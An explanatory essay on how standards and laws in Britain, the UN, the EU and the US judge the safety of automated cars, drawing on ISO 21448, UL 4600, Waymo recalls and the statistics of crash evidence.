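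ISO 21448 covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies". These can be performance limits, such as a camera with too short a range, or insufficiencies of specification. One of ISO's examples is a cruise control whose incomplete specification for following distance lets the car get too close to the vehicle ahead. Another is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign.

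An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. For the lidar certificate, the insufficiency is the missing rule about narrow obstacles, the triggering condition is a pole in the lane, and the hazardous behaviour is driving on. Engineers following ISO 21448 look for such combinations, then change the function or restrict where it can operate. They test the car in the hazardous scenarios they know about, estimate the risk from those they don't, and keep watching for problems after release.

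Regulators and operators can estimate the risk from unknown scenarios without naming them. Suppose a company will accept at most one hazardous behaviour in 10,000 hours of driving. If its cars drive 30,000 hours without one, it can be about 95% confident that they meet the limit. This works even if nobody has thought of a particular hazard, such as a thin pole. But thin poles must be as common on the test roads as on the roads where the cars will operate, and the people reviewing the drives must recognise hazardous behaviour.

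ISO defines "intended functionality" as specified functionality and "intended behaviour" as what the developer considers normal, and notes that this behaviour might not match what the driver expects. A rolling stop was intended behaviour in ISO's sense. Other people's judgement is part of the definition of unreasonable risk, which is a risk that "valid societal moral concepts" make unacceptable.

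Under ISO 21448, a specification counts as insufficient only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or fails to guard against foreseeable misuse. A car that waits an hour behind a broken-down van has a specification gap, since hardly anyone wants it to wait that long, but the standard covers this gap only if the waiting is dangerous.

### The safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A fragment of a safety case for a car with the lidar certificate might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

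| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car hits a fixed object in its lane at most once in 10 million miles |
| Argument | The certificate excludes wide objects, and a camera system detects narrow ones |
| Evidence | The proof of the monitor, and tests in which the camera system missed one pole in 1,000 |
| Assumption | The cars meet at most one narrow pole in the lane per 10,000 miles |
| Indicator | The number of such poles per 10,000 miles in the cars' logs |

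The last row is what UL 4600 calls a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that shows whether part of the argument still holds. Suppose a city installs posts and the cars start meeting 20 of them per 10,000 miles. The expected collision rate rises to one per 500,000 miles. A fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day would exceed the threshold on the first day, but its first collision would take about 50 days on average. The company can learn that its argument has failed before anyone gets hurt.

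The indicator works because somebody wrote down the assumption about poles. If nobody had thought of narrow objects, the table would have no row for them and nothing in the logs would trigger an alarm. UL 4600 reduces this risk by requiring the developer to consider long lists of hazards and common mistakes drawn from other people's experience. It also requires an independent assessment, but an assessor who finds the argument complete may share the developer's blind spots. The standard doesn't prescribe how safe a car must be.

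The UN rules also require a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to add several published sets of driving metrics to the UN's guidance on safety performance indicators, so companies may eventually measure similar things.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer with them than without. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles, which the transport secretary would use when deciding whether to authorise a car. The UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) gives 9 September as the deadline for public comments.

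Some of the principles refer to rules that a program could check, such as speed limits. Most are broader. A car should respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The draft gives no figures for these and doesn't rank the principles.

The government asked for views on what "careful and competent" means, but no clear definition emerged. People mostly described behaviour, such as smooth control and anticipating hazards. Participants in six public workshops did the same, and often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more exact reference, a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That narrows down which driver to compare the car with, but an assessor still has to judge whether the car drives as well as that driver.

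Officials also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. They decided against it because it will be some time before Britain has enough automated cars to produce statistically significant results. Crash records are also unreliable in some regions, and results would arrive only after the authorisation decision. These are good reasons not to rely on a crash target at authorisation, but the decision leaves the transport secretary with a description of a good driver instead of a test.

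### The UN and European rules

The UN forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026. They are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*), and they start in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They use nearly the same general standard as Britain, a "competent and careful" human driver.

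The January draft also included a rule that sounds much stricter, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". How strict it is depends on how "cause" is interpreted. If a car brakes hard for a paper bag and a lorry runs into it, somebody has to decide which driver caused the crash. Sidley notes that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, records explanatory text that British officials proposed in May 2026. Under the proposal, manufacturers would set out how they define a competent and careful driver. Manufacturers could compare the car with a reference driver or assess a set of behaviours. A related proposal on GlobalAutoRegs adds that the guidance should not presume that any one approach is better.

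The choice of reference driver can decide whether an automated car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after 27.7 metres. A driver who brakes equally hard but reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 34.6 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 29 kilometres an hour. An automated car that performs like the second driver passes if it is compared with that driver but fails if it is compared with the first. A company could call either driver competent and careful, and a checker could verify either comparison exactly.

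*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already in force in the European Union. According to a UK government memorandum, it includes performance requirements for different traffic scenarios and criteria for assessing the company's safety management. The European Commission explains in the preamble that the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use. This makes the regulation more testable than the UN or British standard, as long as the situation is among the listed scenarios. The Commission says that regulators should review the uses regularly and add to them if necessary.

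As adopted in 2022, the regulation also included an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show by driving alone that it met this limit. In practice it has to argue from simulations and less serious crashes, which means relying on a model.

In March 2026 the European Commission removed the limit on how many vehicles companies can get approved for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Parking is a sensible place to start, because a car moving slowly around a car park meets fewer kinds of situation than one in a city. When the original regulation was in draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for its safety standards to become stricter over time. Under that proposal, a car that met the standards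 one year could fail them in a later year even if its driving had not changed.

### Federal and Californian law

American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which makes them much easier to test. But they cover features such as brakes and crash protection. As of March 2026, Sidley found no federal regulation for automated driving systems. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Until such rules exist, NHTSA mainly judges driving after the event, by deciding whether a car's behaviour poses an unreasonable risk and warrants a recall.

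If the new requirements also have to be specific and objective, the people writing them will face the same choice as the designers of the lidar certificate. An exact distance for passing a cyclist would be easy to test, but it would be wrong on some roads.

California's rules, which date from 2018, require a company to certify before deploying driverless cars that they can obey the state's traffic laws and that it has concluded from its own tests that they are safe. A law that took effect in July 2026 also lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The state can suspend or restrict a company's permission if it considers the cars unsafe. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

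| Law | What a test can settle | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Compliance with exact traffic rules | What a careful and competent driver would do |
| UN | Whether required equipment, such as a data recorder, works | The choice of reference driver, and which risks are unreasonable |
| European Union | Performance in the listed scenarios | Whether the list is adequate and the safety case convincing |
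| United States | Compliance with vehicle equipment standards | Whether a way of driving is a safety defect |
| California | Compliance with exact traffic rules | Whether the cars are safe enough to stay on the road |

### Mobileye's two-part test

In 2024, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye proposed a two-part test. The whole system's mean time between failures must be at least as long as that of human drivers. The system must also eliminate unreasonable risk, and its provider must be open about which risks it judges unreasonable.

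They add the second part because human statistics include people who drink or text while driving. A computer does neither, so matching the human average is a modest achievement. People also expect drivers to avoid recklessness, such as overtaking on a blind bend, even when nobody gets hurt.

The comparison of the whole system with human drivers and the goal of no driving-policy failures use different meanings of failure. Mobileye counts policy failures separately from perception failures, and it can aim for none because, by its definition, a car that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety never causes an accident. If such a car's following distance led to crashes, they would still count in the comparison with human drivers, which makes that comparison a useful check on the policy goal.

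In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticize "safer than a human" tests. Their objections apply directly to the first part of Mobileye's proposal, though they make them without discussing the proposal.

One objection to comparing automated cars with human drivers is that the result depends on which drivers, cars and roads are included. In Pennsylvania, deaths per mile are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new automated car driven in fair weather on empty city streets would look safe compared with an average that includes old cars, snow and drunk drivers.

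Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which other safety equipment hides the harm done by the computer driver. Suppose people in ordinary cars have ten crashes per million miles. Automatic emergency braking reduces this to seven, but replacing the person with a computer driver in the same car raises it to nine. The automated car crashes less often than ordinary cars, although it would be safer with a person driving.

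A lower death toll can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians might reasonably object. Under Britain's draft principles, cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

The second part of Mobileye's test can accommodate these objections if "unreasonable risk" includes unfair or negligent driving. But then the test depends mostly on that term, and the company decides what it includes. Being open about that decision lets other people object to it, but doesn't oblige the company to change it. The public would have more say if regulators defined the term, as Mobileye recommends.

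### Incident reports and recalls

After release, a company can learn about a bad criterion from how its cars behave. Sidley explains that the draft UN rules require manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the lessons to revise their list of hazards. Each car must also carry a data recorder, according to UN News. Britain's transport secretary must report every year on how well the automated fleet performs. In the United States, companies have had to report certain crashes of automated cars to NHTSA since 2021, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the requirement with simpler reporting.

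A report may lead to a recall, which for software usually means an update. Where the law requires approval, the company may also need the approval authority to extend its approval to the changed software. An American company can install the update without anyone approving the new rule first.

One of Waymo's recalls followed a crash on 21 May 2024, when an empty car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden telephone pole at 8 miles an hour. According to the company's recall report, the perception system could give such an object a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision with it would do. The map also lacked a hard edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley.

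The Waymo car had detected the pole but given it a low damage score. Such a score is a sensible way to keep a car from braking for paper bags, but here it produced a false acceptance. Extra sensors would not necessarily have helped, since they could all have detected the object without changing its score. In June 2024 Waymo recalled 672 cars to correct the map and to change the software so that it gives poles and similar permanent objects a high score.

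Evidence that the change worked is indirect. NHTSA had opened an investigation the week before the crash, after reports of Waymo cars hitting objects such as gates and chains. Waymo announced a second recall in May 2025 to address those collisions, and NHTSA closed the investigation that July. The regulator's evident satisfaction is weaker evidence than a count of pole collisions per million miles before and after the update. The second recall shows how little a rule about poles covers, since a human driver who knows not to hit a pole also knows not to hit a chain, but it doesn't show that the first recall failed.

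Waymo's first software updates to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses did not solve the problem. In November 2025, lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that the cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times that school year. Five of those incidents came after Waymo had told the district about the updates. The updates may have reduced the problem, but checking this would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after them.

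A system that collects only crash reports would have missed these 19 incidents if nobody was hit. It would also have missed Tesla's rolling stops, which caused no known crashes. California's police notices should help find such cases, because an officer can report a violation that harmed nobody. They won't help with behaviour that is legal but unwelcome, such as hesitating at every junction.

### What crash statistics can show

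The UK government's consultation cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than with human drivers. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Fortune later reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

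These results are important evidence about Waymo's criteria as well as its software. Whatever the rules leave out, the cars have still been far less dangerous than human drivers on the roads where they operate. Crash statistics also include crashes caused by hazards that nobody thought to list beforehand.

Evidence about deaths takes much longer to collect. When Koopman and Widen wrote, each robotaxi company had driven perhaps one to three million miles, while human driving in the United States led to about one death every 74 million miles. They estimated that the companies might need a hundred times more driving. Waymo has now driven that much, so the objection that it has driven too little is weaker, but it still applies to a new company.

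To be 95% confident that its cars' death rate was lower than one in 74 million miles, a company would need to drive them 222 million miles without a death, or about 351 million with one. To show that the rate was lower than Britain's, which is one death in 192 million miles, it would need 576 million miles without a death. The calculation assumes that the cars stay the same, but the company will have updated their software many times over that distance.

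Past crashes may be a poor guide to rare events that affect the whole fleet. Koopman and Widen cite a faulty software update and a power cut that disables traffic lights. Either could make hundreds of cars fail together, and the faulty update has no equivalent among human drivers.

Even an exact crash rate shows very little about any one rule. Suppose a fleet has 80 injury crashes in a year when human drivers would have had 400, an 80% improvement. If a bad rule about school buses caused two of the 80, correcting it would raise the improvement to 80.5%. The yearly total could easily change by nine or more by chance, so nobody would notice the correction in the statistics. Parents would still have good reason to care about those two crashes. Koopman and Widen make the same point with the example of a fleet that reduces pedestrian deaths by 90%, but in which every remaining death comes from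 a car rolling through a stop sign.

A regulator can measure compliance with a particular rule more directly by counting how often the cars break it when it applies. If they meet 3,000 stopped school buses and pass none illegally, the regulator can be about 95% confident that they pass illegally less than once in 1,000 encounters. With crash totals alone, the regulator might learn nothing about compliance with the rule until a car hit a child.
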